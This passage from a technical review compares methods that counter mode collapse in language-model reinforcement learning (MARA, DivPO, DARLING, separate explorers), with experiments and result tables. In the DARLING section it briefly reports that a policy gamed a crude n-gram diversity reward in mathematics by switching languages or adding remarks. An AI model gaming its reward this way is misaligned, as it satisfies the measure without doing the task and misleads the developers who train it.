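The added reward exactly offsets the KL penalty for unfamiliar text, which is risky when the reward model makes mistakes. In the earlier example with two summaries, the penalty lowered the strange summary's score by 11.5 points. If the reward model overrates that summary enough to put it above the threshold, and the normal summary is the anchor, MARA adds the 11.5 points back.

GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 at random, with equal rewards for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one number, usually the one it had favoured before training. With MARA, many runs came close to an even split. The optimum should have kept the original ratio of 1s to 2s, so the ordinary runs may have narrowed more than the theory predicts. If that ratio was not already extreme, the path training took must also have contributed to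 the narrowing.

They also used a reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on conversations. The better MARA variant scored 1.60 on a different reward model, compared with 1.28 for the algorithm it modified, and the average number of distinct kinds of response rose from 3.88 to 4.62. An embedding-based measure of diversity hardly changed (0.192 to 0.193) and stayed below the original model's 0.220.

Researchers disagree about what causes the narrowing. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the KL divergence and adds a loss that matches the policy to a target distribution over each group of samples. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction matters less than the rewards, the reference model and $\beta$. For example, reversing the divergence in the penalty still preserves the reference model's ratio between equally good answers.

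*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximising average reward. Its method divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so the policy tends towards choosing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Three outcomes with rewards of 1, 1 and 2 would have probabilities of 25%, 25% and 50%. The method is hard to apply to human preferences because comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards. Adding 10 to all three rewards would fit the same comparisons but change the probabilities to about 32%, 32% and 35%.

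### Rare winners and common losers

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DPO loss but changes which pairs it trains on. The method, DivPO, samples a pool of responses from the model and scores them with a reward model. If the scores run from 0 to 10 and the threshold setting is 30%, responses scoring at least 7 can be winners and those scoring at most 3 can be losers. DivPO then picks the most unusual of the possible winners and the most typical of the possible losers. It can measure how unusual a response is by its probability under the model, by how common its words are, or by asking another language model.

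DivPO leaves the sampler unchanged, but the way it selects pairs also changes what the policy learns to prefer. With unlimited data, pairs that people label fairly lead to the same optimum whichever policy generated the responses. DivPO's pairs are not a fair sample of preferences, because a good response is more likely to be selected as the winner if it is rare. Training on these pairs therefore rewards rarity as if it were a human preference.

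In one test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to invent a person's first name, city of birth and occupation. Any correctly formatted answer earned the full reward. "Different answers" is the number of distinct values divided by the number of valid outputs, averaged over names, cities and occupations.

| Training | Different answers | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.1% | 45.5% |
| DPO, offline | 20.4% | 99.3% |
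| DPO, online | 8.5% | 100.0% |
| DivPO by word frequency, offline | 45.0% | 98.7% |
| DivPO by word frequency, online | 54.1% | 99.8% |

Online DPO narrowed the model's outputs far more than offline DPO did, although the reward never favoured one name over another. Lanchantin and colleagues note that in online training, as the model's outputs narrow, so does its training data. A separate explorer is meant to interrupt that loop, so the result is some evidence for using one as well as for DivPO. However, the task repeated a single prompt many times, which may exaggerate the effect.

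When the task was to list five words for a story, DivPO with a 30% threshold used 74.6% more distinct words than DPO but scored 6.4% lower on the reward model. In full stories written from those lists, the most permissive setting raised the number of distinct words from 708 to 921, but the score fell from 0.164 to 0.153, below the 0.161 for stories written from the original model's lists. These counts are weak evidence of whether the stories had different plots.

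### Rewarding a different meaning

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes DARLING, a method that rewards differences in meaning. A classifier trained on human judgements groups responses that say essentially the same thing. A response's diversity is the share of the other responses that fall outside its group, and DARLING multiplies the response's quality score by this share. If only two of four jokes about programming use the same pun, each of those two gets 2/3 of its quality score and the other two get their full scores.

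Multiplying quality by diversity causes trouble if the reward model gives negative scores. A distinct response with a score of -2 keeps the full -2, while a repeated one gets -1.33, so DARLING favours repetition when scores are negative. Li and colleagues also tried standardising quality and diversity and adding them, which avoids the problem, and got similar results.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts and included DivPO among the baselines. DARLING also drops GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, because this step magnifies small, noisy differences in reward. The table separates that change from the diversity reward:

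| Training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Creative-writing win rate | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 7.1% | 5.28 |
| DivPO | 43.5% | 54.4% | 4.34 |
| GRPO | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| GRPO without the division | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Diversity reward, with the division | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| DARLING | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Dropping the division accounts for more than half of DARLING's gain over GRPO on AlpacaEval 2 and nearly all of its gain in creative writing. Diversity more than doubles when the diversity reward is added, an increase that dropping the division does not explain. On a set of hard prompts, DARLING won 31.1% of comparisons and GRPO won 33.9%, though the margins of error overlap.

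How diversity is measured also matters. When Li and colleagues replaced the classifier with a count of distinct four-word sequences, quality stayed similar but the number of distinct responses fell to 3.59. In mathematics, the policy exploited this cruder reward by switching languages or adding remarks about the problem's difficulty.

With a classifier trained for mathematics, DARLING raised Qwen3-4B's pass@1 to 26.9% and its pass@128 to 61.0%, compared with 23.4% and 53.4% under GRPO. Li and colleagues attribute the gains to better exploration during training. The changed objective could also explain them, as with other bonuses in a single policy. Training a second policy on DARLING's samples, with a reward for correctness alone, would help separate the two explanations.

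### A separate explorer, a different objective, or both

A single policy with enough entropy can do its own exploring. The table returns to the three-response example and shows how often the policy gives response C for three entropy weights, with $\beta=0.1$ throughout:

| Reward estimate | $\tau=0.1$ (ordinary RLHF) | $\tau=0.2$ | $\tau=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| C wrongly at 0 | 0.0002% | 0.11% | 13% |
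| C correctly at 2 | 99.9% | 96% | 52% |

At $\tau=1$ the policy soon learns that C is better, without a second network. But it still gives users A or B almost half the time, so its average reward is 1.52 instead of nearly 2. The developer may want this if people's tastes differ, but it is a serious loss of quality if C is the correct answer to a factual question.

Using a separate exploration policy avoids this compromise. A developer could deploy a policy with $\tau=0.2$, which keeps some variety and an average reward of 1.96. While the reward estimate was wrong, that policy alone would include C in only about 4% of batches of forty responses, whereas an explorer with $\tau=1$ would include it in 99.6%. The explorer's responses provide the data to correct the reward estimate, and the deployed policy's entropy weight determines how strongly it favors responses with higher estimated reward.

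These methods are easy to combine with a separate explorer. SPL's loss accepts pairs from any source, including the explorer. MARA and DARLING can use a reward model fitted to the explorer's comparisons, and DivPO can select from a pool that includes the explorer's responses. MARA might also train a better explorer than a plain entropy bonus would, since it spreads probability only over responses that score well. Its threshold would have to be low, though, or the explorer would miss the underrated responses it is supposed to find.

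*Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence that the two aims are distinct. It compares a bonus for answers that have been rare across all of training with a bonus for variety within each batch. The first led to more solved questions, while the second is meant to increase variety when the model is used. The paper notes that a policy can, in principle, explore well over time and still end up nearly deterministic, but the two bonuses complemented each other in its experiments.

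*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* comes closest to varying both the sampler and the objective. It compares taking both responses from the current policy with taking one from the previous round's policy and one from the reference model. It also varies the strength of its exploration bonus and the KL coefficient. But these are separate ablations, and neither sampler is a trained explorer.

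The five-run experiment proposed earlier would need a sixth run to test the combination of pairs from the entropy-seeking explorer and an entropy bonus in the deployed policy. Researchers could then see whether the bonus improves calibration by the same amount with either source of pairs.
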